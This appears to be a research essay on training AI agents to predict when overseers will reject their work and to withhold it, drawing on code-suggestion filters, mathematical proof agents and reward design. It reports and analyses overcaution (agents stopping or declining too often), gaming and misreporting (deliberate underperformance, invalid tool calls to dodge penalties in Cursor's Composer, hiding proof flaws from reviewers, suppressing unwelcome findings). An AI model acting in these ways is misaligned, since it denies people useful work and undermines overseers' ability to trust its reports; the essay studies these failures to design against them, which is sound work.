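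Besides asking whether the overseer would like the work, the agent can ask whether the overseer would approve of withholding it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives a related example, in which Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by deceiving him, but is put off by imagining what Hugh would think of the plan. Similarly, a client who hates the report would probably still be appalled to learn that the agent had withheld it. The post offers no method for building such an agent, and notes that the imagined overseer may differ from the real one and can't judge a plan that the real one wouldn't understand.

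*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns part of Christiano's idea into a training method. The overseer rewards actions that seem likely to turn out well, and the agent is not trained to pursue rewards beyond its next step. This discourages elaborate schemes for winning approval later, but the overseer's approval can still reflect a dislike of bad news.

The opposing worry is that agents will suppress ideas because they model people well. Suppose an agent has a proposal that would alarm its overseer at first but that the overseer would welcome after long thought. The better the agent predicts the alarm, the more reliably it can avoid causing it by keeping the proposal to itself. Overseers can make this less likely by not penalising an agent for raising something unwelcome, although that takes restraint when they are most annoyed.

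*Training AI to do alignment research* describes the same risk for research agents, which might learn a great deal about the minimum wage but tell politicians what suits their ideology. The post proposes training agents on questions where graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and relying on honest reporting to carry over to contested questions. It acknowledges that graders' politics would still have some influence. A commenter objected that an agent might recognise when people know how to evaluate its work, and behave differently otherwise.

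Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, an overseer should sometimes make an agent consult them even if it already knows what they want, so that it will also ask when it is wrong about that. An overseer could similarly insist on seeing some of the work that an agent is sure they would reject.

### How people withhold work they expect others to reject

Scientists have long done something similar by not writing up null results, meaning those with no detectable effect. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments run through a US programme with competitive peer review. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null results. Reviewers had approved every design in advance, so poor design is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the null results were never written up, so no journal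 had the chance to reject them.

Of the 26 researchers who explained why in detail, 15 had abandoned the project because they believed null results could not be published, even if they found them interesting. They may well have been right about the journals, but many such decisions together leave readers with a misleading picture of the evidence. An agent could produce the same distortion within a single task. If it tries 20 useless changes to a web page and one appears to increase sales by chance, an overseer who sees only that one will probably adopt it.

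The comparison shows that accurate forecasts of rejection can still suppress sound work, and that the forecasts then go untested. But the two cases differ in effort and scale. A researcher needs weeks to write a paper, time that could go to another project, while an agent can report a null result in a sentence. The researchers also made their decisions separately, while thousands of copies of one model might all withhold the same kind of finding.

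In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) report four studies of why employees keep quiet at work. They identified beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted, such as that it is wrong to embarrass the boss in public, or that a manager will take criticism of a procedure personally. Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers controlled for other influences. Such beliefs can silence someone whose current boss would welcome the criticism.

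An agent trained on one group of overseers could make the same mistake with another. Language models also learn from human writing, which presumably contains plenty of advice about not upsetting the boss. But employees worry about their careers, and an agent has no career. Penalties during training might produce similar silence without that worry, but the study of employees can't show whether they do. It also doesn't show that all silence is harmful, since it is sometimes sensible to wait for solid data before criticising a procedure.

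### Style and findings

A developer might reply that the agent should simply follow the overseer's taste in style and never hide a finding. This is a good rule. If a client prefers short sentences and blue charts, the agent should supply them. The rule fits the distinction Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw between respecting a preference and endorsing a mistake. The effect of instructions in Wu and Mao's experiments suggests that agents can follow a similar rule.

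However, training on verdicts won't necessarily teach the rule. The late o3 checkpoint followed what it believed the grader wanted both on quotation marks, where nothing was at stake, and on whether to keep a promise. This suggests that a developer has to deliberately teach a model to treat the two differently, then test whether it does. The run included no safety training, so it doesn't show that a model can't learn the difference.

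The boundary between style and substance is also hard to draw, because a change that affects only layout or wording can still hide a finding. A busy client may never see the forecast loss if it moves from the first page to an appendix, and may not realize the project will lose money if the report calls the loss "a challenging financial outlook." It is better to treat a change as a matter of style if a client who reads the revised report in the usual way would come away with the same understanding of the findings.

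Some style preferences, such as a one-page limit, force the agent to leave out findings. It should keep the ones that matter most to the client's decision. The forecast loss belongs on that page even if the client would rather read about the project's popularity with staff. If the client says in advance that profitability is outside the agent's remit, the agent can leave out the analysis, but it should say in a sentence that it found a serious problem there and offer to explain.

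## Systems that already hold back work they expect to fail

Some code editors already hide suggestions that they predict the programmer will reject. Some mathematical agents instead try to check whether their work is correct, and return nothing if it fails those checks.

### Hiding code suggestions

Early versions of GitHub Copilot showed a suggested continuation in grey text whenever a programmer paused. The programmer accepted it with a keystroke or rejected it by typing on. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when showing a suggestion saves time. Checking it takes a few seconds, and the programmer may also have to wait for it to appear. If the programmer accepts it, they edit the suggested code instead of writing their own. Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if

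probability of acceptance > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a line takes 20 seconds to write, 4 seconds to edit and 4 seconds to check, and the suggestion appears instantly. Accepting it saves 16 seconds of writing time after editing, so the tool should show it only if the chance of acceptance is above 4/16, or 25%. The stopping formula gives the equivalent threshold, a 75% chance of rejection, if there is nothing to salvage and no stop report to read.

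Mozannar and colleagues could not apply their rule directly because their best predictions of checking time were hardly better than guessing the median every time. Instead, they predicted only acceptance and limited mistakes by requiring that at least a chosen share of the hidden suggestions be ones the programmer would have rejected.

Their method uses two models in sequence. The first estimates the chance of acceptance from the code so far and the recent session, before Copilot generates anything. If a programmer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, they will probably reject the next one. When the first model's estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the system acts on it, which avoids generating a suggestion only to hide it. Otherwise Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model decides whether to show it, using the suggested code as an extra input. The first model has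 an AUROC of 0.63 and the second about 0.80. Kaddour and colleagues' agents scored between 0.51 and 0.64 when they predicted their own success before or after the work, though on a very different task.

The researchers tested the method on two weeks of Copilot use by 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, who saw almost 169,000 suggestions. In the part of the data reserved for testing, programmers accepted 22.5%. The method could hide 25.3% of suggestions with 94.7% of its decisions correct, or 52.9% with 91.3% correct. These success rates are less impressive than they look, because hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time. It is more informative to count the wanted suggestions that each setting loses:

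| Per 1,000 suggestions | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 253 | 529 |
| Hidden, and the programmer would have rejected it | 240 | 483 |
| Hidden, but the programmer would have accepted it | 13 | 46 |
| Share of all wanted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |

With the times in the example, hiding an unwanted suggestion saves 4 seconds and hiding a wanted one loses 12. The cautious setting saves about 13 minutes per 1,000 suggestions and the aggressive setting saves about 23, even though it hides a fifth of the suggestions programmers wanted.

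Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, a figure they expect to be too high. Their formula overstates the rate because it removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions. It should remove accepted suggestions equal to 4.6% of all suggestions shown, which gives a rate of about 38%.

The tool cannot observe much of what determines acceptance. In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking about the code or looking something up. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. An agent that predicts whether a maintainer will reject its work has the same difficulty, because it cannot observe whether the maintainer is busy or distracted.

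### From recorded sessions to live use

All of these figures come from replaying old records, which cannot show whether hiding suggestions makes developers more productive. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) reports a live test with 34 developers over two weeks. Each coding session used one of four filters or no filter. The best filter held back 34% of requests, and developers accepted 1.44% of suggestions, compared with 1.42% without a filter. If those rates count only the suggestions developers saw, as the description of the measure implies, hiding a third of suggestions at random would have produced about the same acceptance rate.

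A simpler filter, modelled on the one in Copilot, did much worse. On recorded data, it had let through 66% of the automatic suggestions that developers accepted and blocked 65% of those they rejected. In live use, it held back 29% of requests, and the acceptance rate fell to 0.62%. The tool had also begun offering suggestions at many more points in the code, so the filter was handling requests unlike those in its training data. An agent trained to withhold work could run into the same problem when it moves to a new project.

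De Moor and colleagues trained the filters to let through requests that developers made with a key press, even if the developer had gone on to reject the resulting suggestion. They reasoned that someone who asks for a suggestion wants to see one. The same choice would suit agents well, because an overseer who has asked for a piece of work has a stronger claim to see it than a maintainer who receives an unsolicited patch.

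### Predicting acceptance without reading the code

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 interactions between developers and a coding assistant at a large technology company and trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. The network was right 97.3% of the time on later data, but developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92.2% of the time. It correctly identified 86.4% of the accepted suggestions, so a tool that relied on it would hide about one wanted suggestion in seven.

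Seven of the network's twelve inputs summarise the developer's recent history, four summarise the project's, and the last is the version of the code editor. None describes the suggestion itself. The editor version mattered most, apparently because it tracks changes in the underlying model and in the software libraries that developers use. The share of suggestions that the developer had recently accepted came second, and removing it lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points.

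Like the coding agent that based its forecast on a project's history, the network does not assess the work itself. That is tolerable for a line of code that the programmer can type in seconds, but not for a patch. Such a filter can also perpetuate itself, because a developer who rejected many suggestions last week will see fewer this week and have fewer chances to accept one.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the filter that the company was already using, which relied on simple measurements such as the number of lines before the cursor. It identified only 15% of the suggestions that developers accepted and would have hidden the rest. A bad filter like this can more easily stay in use because developers don't complain about suggestions they never see. A general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, identified only 4% of the accepted suggestions when the researchers gave it the network's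 inputs and asked it to make the same prediction. This suggests that an agent needs training on an overseer's actual decisions and can't just guess from a summary of them.

### Rewarding acceptance

A developer can also train the model that writes the suggestions to stay quiet when it expects rejection. Suppose that an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing the suggestion is

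0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it is worthwhile only if p is above 25%. In general, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection makes showing worthwhile when the probability of acceptance is above t. The rewards of 1 and −1 in the earlier example put the threshold at 50%. For the patch with a stopping threshold of 77.5%, the right rewards would be 0.775 and −0.225, which make delivery worthwhile above a 22.5% chance of acceptance.

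The rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 are in the same ratio as the times in the first example, where the programmer gains 12 seconds from an accepted suggestion and loses 4 to a rejected one. They fit that line of code, but they would be the same for a single word or a whole function. Suppose a word has a 90% chance of acceptance, takes 1 second to check and saves 2 seconds of typing if accepted. A function has a 40% chance, takes 10 seconds to check and saves 60 if accepted. The word earns a higher average reward than the function, 0.65 against 0.15, although it saves the programmer less than a second on average and the function saves 14.

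Mozannar and colleagues warned that choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance favours short pieces. The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole. They tested this on 164 Python problems with known correct solutions, cutting each solution off at every possible point so that the candidates ranged from the first word to the complete answer. A model trained to predict acceptance then chose the candidate it rated most likely to be accepted. The complete answer was always the most useful choice. But when the programmer had already written at least one line, the model chose a candidate from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it chose the shortest candidate, which might be just the word "return".

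One weakness of the experiment is that the model had learned from Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short. The researchers also ranked existing text and did not train a model to produce new suggestions. But GitHub later had a similar experience with its product. It originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, and GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on this measure could favour many simple, short suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the suggested characters programmers accept and keep. For a separate model that suggests a programmer's next edit, GitHub uses reinforcement learning with a grader that has explicit criteria for bad suggestions.

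A coding agent could exploit an acceptance reward in the same way by fixing spelling mistakes and leaving difficult bugs alone. Its acceptance rate would rise and it would rarely have to withhold anything, but maintainers would get less of the help they need. The reward has to reflect how much the accepted work is worth, which is harder to measure than whether somebody pressed a key to accept it. Agents that work over many steps are also harder to reward accurately, because a single verdict at the end has to cover every step.

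### Mathematical agents that return no answer

Checking a proof takes far longer than checking a line of code. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, has one component that proposes a solution, another that looks for flaws, and a third that revises. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports two versions' attempts at the ten FirstProof problems in February 2026. Both versions returned candidate solutions to the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported "No solution found" or ran out of time.

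Feng and colleagues designed the agent to filter its own answers because they think unreliability is the main obstacle to wider use of AI in mathematics. Experts have little time to check proofs, and the researchers suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if they were more accurate.

For each of the six problems, a majority of the experts consulted judged at least one version's solution correct, though on one problem the vote was five to two. Experts accepted four of the first version's six solutions and five of the second's. A mathematician who received only the first version's answers would have spent time on one proof with a critical error and another that lacked necessary detail. The researchers used their own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem.

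An agent can decline most problems and still send reviewers mostly bad work. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia offered solutions to 212 of about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and held back on roughly 70%. Mathematicians could grade 200 of the solutions and found 137 wrong. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Feng and colleagues used a later version with better components for FirstProof, so easier problems or luck don't fully explain its higher success rate there, but six answers are too few to measure the improvement.

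Other systems solved some of the problems that Aletheia left blank. InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved problems 4 and 6, both of which Aletheia had declined. People at OpenAI helped select the best of several attempts. OpenAI at first counted its answer to problem 2 as correct too, but withdrew the claim after a logical flaw was found. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts judged eight of its system's ten solutions correct, so the system must have solved at least two of the four problems Aletheia left blank. It did so after the official solutions had become public.

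These successes prove that AI could solve the problems, but not that Aletheia withheld anything valuable, because its unfinished attempts may have been worthless. One version did finish an answer to problem 3, but a final automated check labelled it "wrong" and removed it. A reader who is told only that the agent found no solution can't tell whether such a draft exists. When Zhao and colleagues' system can't prove the full claim, it records the strongest partial result it has and marks which part remains unproved. The mathematician who wanted the lemma from a failed proof would get it from this system, but not from one that returns no answer.

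### How much a strict checker misses

QED, an open-source agent for mathematical proofs, has the most accurate filter among these systems. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave it 18 unsolved research projects from seven experts or groups of experts. One component writes a proof, and a separate one checks it without access to the first one's reasoning. The checker first compares the statement proved with the original problem, word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement and present it as the one requested. It also looks up every cited theorem. It goes through the argument step by step only if the proof passes these tests.

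In the runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the checker, it passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. If an expert had needed two days to review each proof, reviewing all 214 would have taken 428 days, compared with 34 days for the 17.

With a perfect score on 17 proofs, the true error rate could still be about one in six. The evidence may be even weaker because QED solved only five of the 18 projects, so several of the proofs probably came from the same project and shared much of their reasoning.

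The score also leaves out the 197 candidates that the checker rejected. If 5% of those were sound, the checker would have missed about ten good proofs and found 17, or only 63% of the total. A checker can improve its record on what it passes by rejecting more, so an overseer also needs to know how many good proofs it rejects.

Wrongly rejecting a proof does less harm in QED than in a system that stops after a rejection. QED sends the proof back with the checker's objections and, depending on how serious they are, repairs the argument, changes the plan, or starts again. Many of the 197 were probably intermediate drafts, so a sound draft that the checker rejected might reappear in a form that it accepts. The mistake then wastes only some computing time, and the proof is lost for good only if QED runs out of attempts.

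Repeated checking can also lead an agent to hide flaws. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which AI reviewers must approve a report before an agent can mark it as finished. An agent that cannot repair a flaw occasionally revises the argument until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw, which makes it harder for people to find too. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, and there is no sign of it in QED's 17 accepted proofs. But an agent that has learned to satisfy its own checker will forecast too low a chance of rejection.

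Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the opposite mistake in *Bolzano*, which reports a much larger experiment. They ran their agent on about 3,800 open problems from research papers and workshops, and an automated screen picked out 485 results as promising enough for people to assess. They estimate, partly from language models' judgments, that 214 of these solved the problem. They checked four results carefully and had the original papers' authors confirm them, though in two cases those authors had reviewed only the main idea.

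Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,300 or so results. Zámečník and colleagues state that "screening can itself miss useful output" and that they therefore cannot count all of those problems as unsolved. If 1% of the unreviewed results contained a solution, the screen would have hidden about 33 solutions. Finding out would require people to read some of the results that the screen passed over.

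### Losing a suggestion and losing a proof

When a code editor wrongly hides a suggestion, the programmer types the line without knowing anything was missing, and another suggestion will probably appear within a minute. But if an agent withholds a correct proof, a mathematician may spend months looking for one or give up on the problem.

Suppose a proof would save a mathematician 100 days of work and takes two days to check. The stopping threshold is (100 − 2)/100, or 98%, so the agent should withhold a draft only if it is almost certain the mathematician would reject it. Withholding a good proof loses 98 days and withholding a bad one saves two, a ratio of 49 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the code suggestion.

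Marc Lackenby, a mathematician and one of the first users of Zheng and colleagues' system, found that a rejected proof can have value, although the 98% threshold is based on the assumption that it has none. He asked the system about a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a finite group by a set of generators and a list of equations that the generators satisfy. The problem is whether every finite group has a description in which deleting any one equation would leave an infinite group.

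The system produced an argument that the answer is yes, and one of its reviewers found a gap. The system still gave Lackenby the argument, marked as incorrect, with the reviewer's criticism. He thought it contained a "really, really clever proof strategy", and on reading the criticism he realised he could fill the gap. The system then used his correction to write a complete proof. An agent that withheld every proof it believed to be wrong would have judged this one correctly but left the problem unsolved.

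Lackenby knew the field well, and he remarked that the system works best for users who do. Someone less expert might have wasted days on the same draft. Lackenby was also reading only one argument, on a problem he had chosen. An expert facing QED's 214 candidates would have had to ignore most of them, whatever the stopping threshold. When there is more work than anyone can read, the agent has to rank it, and a draft with a clever idea and one identified gap should rank well above one that fails throughout.

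Wrongly withholding a patch for an open-source project is almost as tolerable a mistake as wrongly withholding a code suggestion. Wrongly withholding the two-hour patch lost 93 minutes, while correctly withholding a bad one saved 27, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. But the code editors' filters learned from tens of thousands of decisions, many by the same people, and one of the filters still failed in live use. A typical project's maintainers have judged far fewer patches from agents, usually too few to give an agent a sound reason to withhold one. The agent will usually have to find that reason in the patch itself, as QED's checker does with a proof.

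## Training an agent to forecast rejection and stop

A developer can reward an agent for accurate forecasts, reward it for stopping, or train it to imitate worked examples of deciding whether to stop. Researchers have studied all three, but with agents that predicted whether they would be right, not whether an overseer would discard their work.

### Rewarding an accurate forecast

If a developer wants honest forecasts, the reward has to be highest, on average, when the agent states the true probability as far as its information allows. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score becomes one when subtracted from 1, so that higher is better. If rejection counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, the reward is 1 − (forecast − outcome)². Suppose that a patch has a 70% chance of rejection:

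| Forecast of rejection | Reward if rejected | Reward if accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Without the squaring, the agent would learn to sound certain. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the true chance were 70%, a forecast of 70% would get an average reward of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% would get 0.70.

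In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Ashutosh Hathidara used this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. After each action, the model output the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. During training it made six attempts at each task, and the result of each attempt served as the label for every forecast made during it. Earlier methods rewarded a model for accurately predicting whether its current answer or step was correct. That works less well for long tasks, where many steps can lead to success.

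Hathidara tested the trained model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The AUROC of its forecasts over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. A control model that learned only to write its forecasts in the right format reached 0.71. Of the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. About 20% of all attempts succeeded.

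Calibration improved much more. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success shrank from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. But much of this improvement came from the model lowering its average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, when only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent can improve its calibration this way without being able to identify which work to hold back.

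A forecast can also have a good AUROC because the agent can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, or because it can tell which of its attempts are going badly. Hathidara separated these by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, the AUROC for those comparisons was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version met Hathidara's preset criterion for improvement. The model had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and to do so earlier. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained model gave every task a 50% chance at the first step. After training, its first forecasts, made before any feedback from the task, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

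Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. The AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt. Hathidara trained each ALFWorld version only once, so some of the difference between the two environments may be luck.

An agent that recognises hard tasks can ask for help before it starts, but this ability is less useful for deciding whether to deliver a finished patch. Suppose an agent writes six patches for a task and only one works. If it forecasts from the task's difficulty alone, it will give each patch an 83% chance of failing. An agent that withholds every patch with a chance of failure above 77.5% would then withhold the good one along with the five bad ones. To do better, it needs evidence about the particular patch, such as a bug it finds by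 checking the code.

This method also needs many outcomes. Hathidara's training ran for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks, for a total of 2,880 attempts. Success in a game can be scored automatically, but a maintainer who spent half an hour reviewing each attempt would need 1,440 hours. Old records require less work, and Hathidara also trained the model on these, using one recorded attempt per game or shopping task. Across three environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a predictor that used only the number of steps in the attempt and the amount the model had written scored 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model's forecasts still scored 0.63–0.81, so it had learned more than the link between long attempts and failure. But records with one attempt per task can't be used to test whether an agent can tell its good attempts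 from its bad ones at the same task.

### Rewarding the stop

Even an agent that forecasts well needs an incentive to act on its forecasts. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a model stop at any point while it writes an answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward between the two. The model should therefore stop as soon as its chance of finishing with a correct answer falls below the reward for stopping.

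The stop reward therefore sets the stopping threshold. If an accepted patch earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, an agent should stop when the chance of rejection exceeds 1 minus the stop reward. A stop reward of 0.225 gives the 77.5% threshold from the first patch example. The earlier rewards for that patch, 0.775 for acceptance, −0.225 for rejection and 0 for stopping, create the same incentive because each is 0.225 lower than its counterpart here.

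If the developer sets the stop reward at 0.5 instead, the agent will hold back a patch with a 60% chance of rejection. Delivering that patch would gain the overseer 18 minutes on average, while stopping loses 3, so the mistake leaves the overseer 21 minutes worse off. With a stop reward of 0.05, the agent will deliver a patch with a 90% chance of rejection, which loses the overseer 18 minutes on average, 15 more than stopping would.

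A stop reward that suits the overseer can still be too high for a weak agent in training. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. If an agent at that level could not tell its successes from its failures, it would earn an average of 0.22 by delivering everything and 0.225 by always stopping. Training would push it towards always stopping, and it would then get no more practice at the task. A developer could avoid this by training the agent to do the work first and introducing the stop reward later.

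Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the model's estimates are exact, stopping by their rule never does worse on average than never stopping. But the rule can stop too soon, because it compares stopping now only with carrying on to the end, not with stopping later. Suppose a patch has a 20% chance of being good and a quick test would show whether it is. Stopping at once earns 0.225. Running the test, then stopping only if the patch fails, earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.38 on average. Davidov and colleagues recognise this value of waiting, and show that a rule that decides at one fixed, later point can do better when attempts recover from a bad stretch. An agent should therefore run all its quick checks before it stops.

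The researchers trained a small network to read a language model's internal activations and predict whether its answer would be correct. They cut the answer off when the predicted chance of success fell too low, but did not train the language models themselves to stop. A network trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on competition problems as one trained on those problems. On average, the cut came in the first half of the answer, which saved both computing time and the reader's time.

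The cutoff is set by choosing what share of answers to stop. The network therefore only has to rank answers correctly, since poor calibration doesn't change their order. But a fixed share can stop too many answers when the mix of work changes. An agent set to withhold 60 of every 100 patches would withhold at least 31 good ones on a project where only 29 of every 100 are doomed.

A fixed stop reward also does not account for how much of the work is done. Davidov and colleagues suggest varying the reward with the situation, because a problem the model has nearly solved may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

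### Teaching the agent to compare costs

A developer can also show the model how to reach good decisions instead of rewarding them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with Qwen3.5-9B through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses. Each response followed a template that took the prediction's likely accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the chance of error by how many times worse an error was than escalating, and escalated if the product exceeded 1.

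For example, if the accuracy is 90% and an error is four times as bad as escalating, the product is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is below 1, so the model should act. If an error is 20 times as bad, the product is 2, so the model should escalate.

The researchers trained the model on hotel bookings, loan applications and toxic comments, with errors set at 2 to 50 times as bad as escalating. After training, it chose correctly in 98% to 100% of test cases, including cases about film preferences, which were not in its training. Before fine-tuning, it chose correctly 62% of the time when errors were four times as bad as escalating, or 79% if the prompt stated how bad errors were compared with escalating and the model was allowed to reason.

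These scores depend on the prompt supplying the accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It made the right choice in about 84% of cases, but this overstates its ability because a made-up figure can still lead to the right choice. If an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% sure, so any of the made-up figures leads to the right choice in most cases. When an error was four times as bad, the threshold was 75%, just below the made-up figures, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

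The same template would work for a patch. If the chance of rejection is 80%, delivering is worth 0.2 × 120 − 30 = −6 minutes and stopping is worth −3, so the agent should stop. If the agent instead invents a 70% chance of rejection, delivering appears to be worth 6 minutes, so it will deliver.

Fine-tuning on cost comparisons can't replace a good forecast, but it has two advantages over a fixed stop reward, which builds one threshold into the model. An agent that has learned the calculation can set different thresholds for a maintainer who needs ten minutes for a review and one who needs ninety. The overseer can also read the calculation and correct a wrong number. Neither study tried the obvious combination of training the forecast on outcomes and then having the agent use it in the calculation.

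### Stopping too often

An agent that stops too often can appear to be improving. Davidov and colleagues report results for two small models, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, on competition mathematics problems from OlympiadBench when the network cut off nine in ten answers. Suppose that, as with a patch, a correct answer is worth 120 minutes, reviewing an answer takes 30 minutes, and reading a stop report takes 3 minutes.

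| Per 100 problems | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, never stopping | 16 | 43 |
| Correct answers, stopping on 90 problems | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Accuracy of delivered answers, stopping on 90 | 64% | 91% |
| Overseer's net gain, never stopping | −1,080 minutes | 2,160 minutes |
| Overseer's net gain, stopping on 90 | 198 minutes | 522 minutes |

Stopping makes Phi-3 modestly helpful to the overseer instead of a burden. With Qwen2.5-Math, the delivered answers become far more accurate, but the overseer loses about three quarters of the model's benefit. In both cases, the network beat the best alternative method at the same stopping rate. The answers that method delivered were 34% correct for Phi-3 and 75% correct for Qwen2.5-Math. A good method for choosing which answers to withhold does not help if the developer sets the wrong stopping rate.

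Davidov and colleagues found that accuracy among the remaining answers rose with the amount of stopping. Since a higher stop reward causes more stopping, their results suggest that a higher reward makes the remaining answers more accurate, although they write that a lower one does.

One sign that an agent has learned to stop too often is that the work it delivers becomes more accurate while the total amount of good work falls. A developer can check for this by giving the agent tasks it solved before the training and counting how many it now declines. The usual remedy is to lower the reward for stopping. The training also needs to include plenty of tasks the agent can finish, because impossible tasks alone don't teach it when to continue. For example, when Chen and colleagues selected a customer-service agent's harness based on stopping alone, the agent completed far fewer of the tasks that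 were possible.

### Failing on purpose

An agent that forecasts the outcome of its own work can make a forecast of failure come true by trying less. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success if it tries. It gets a Brier reward of 0.75 if it tries and forecasts 50%, but a reward of 1 if it fails on purpose and forecasts certain failure.

Rewarding success as well removes this incentive, provided that success counts for enough. Let *p* be the chance of success if the agent tries, and suppose that success earns 1. An agent that tries and forecasts honestly earns, on average,

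*p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*²

An agent that fails on purpose earns 1, which is less than the average reward for trying if it has any chance of success. But if the developer makes the forecast reward count three times as much as success, an agent with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.3 + 3 × 0.79 = 2.67 by trying and 3 by failing on purpose. In general, failing on purpose earns more if the weight on the forecast, relative to success, exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. A developer can prevent this by never giving the forecast more weight than success.

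Hathidara gave the Brier reward and task success equal weight in the simplest ALFWorld version, with a small extra term to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%. The success rate was 20.1% before training and 19.4% after, which gives no sign of deliberate failure. An overall rate could still miss a decline on hard tasks, where failing on purpose loses the agent the least expected reward. A more sensitive test would run the same tasks with and without asking for a forecast. If the agent does worse when asked for one, especially on tasks where it predicts failure, it may be trying less.

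A developer can also have a separate model make the forecast. The network that Davidov and colleagues used reads the language model's activations but doesn't influence the answer before the cutoff, so it can't improve its score by spoiling the work. The developer has to avoid rewarding the model that does the work for the accuracy of these forecasts, because that would give it an incentive to spoil the work.

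### Avoiding the penalty without doing better

Training on rejection can also teach an agent to avoid rejection without improving its work, as has happened in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. It first used the method on Tab, its tool for suggesting code.

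Composer often has to make a tool call, a structured request to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call never led to a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This amounts to silent withholding, since the user gets neither the work nor a reason. It suggests that the model could predict to some degree which tasks it would fail, though the post gives no figures for that. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid tool calls as bad examples.

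Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making a risky edit, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits, but they don't describe the change.

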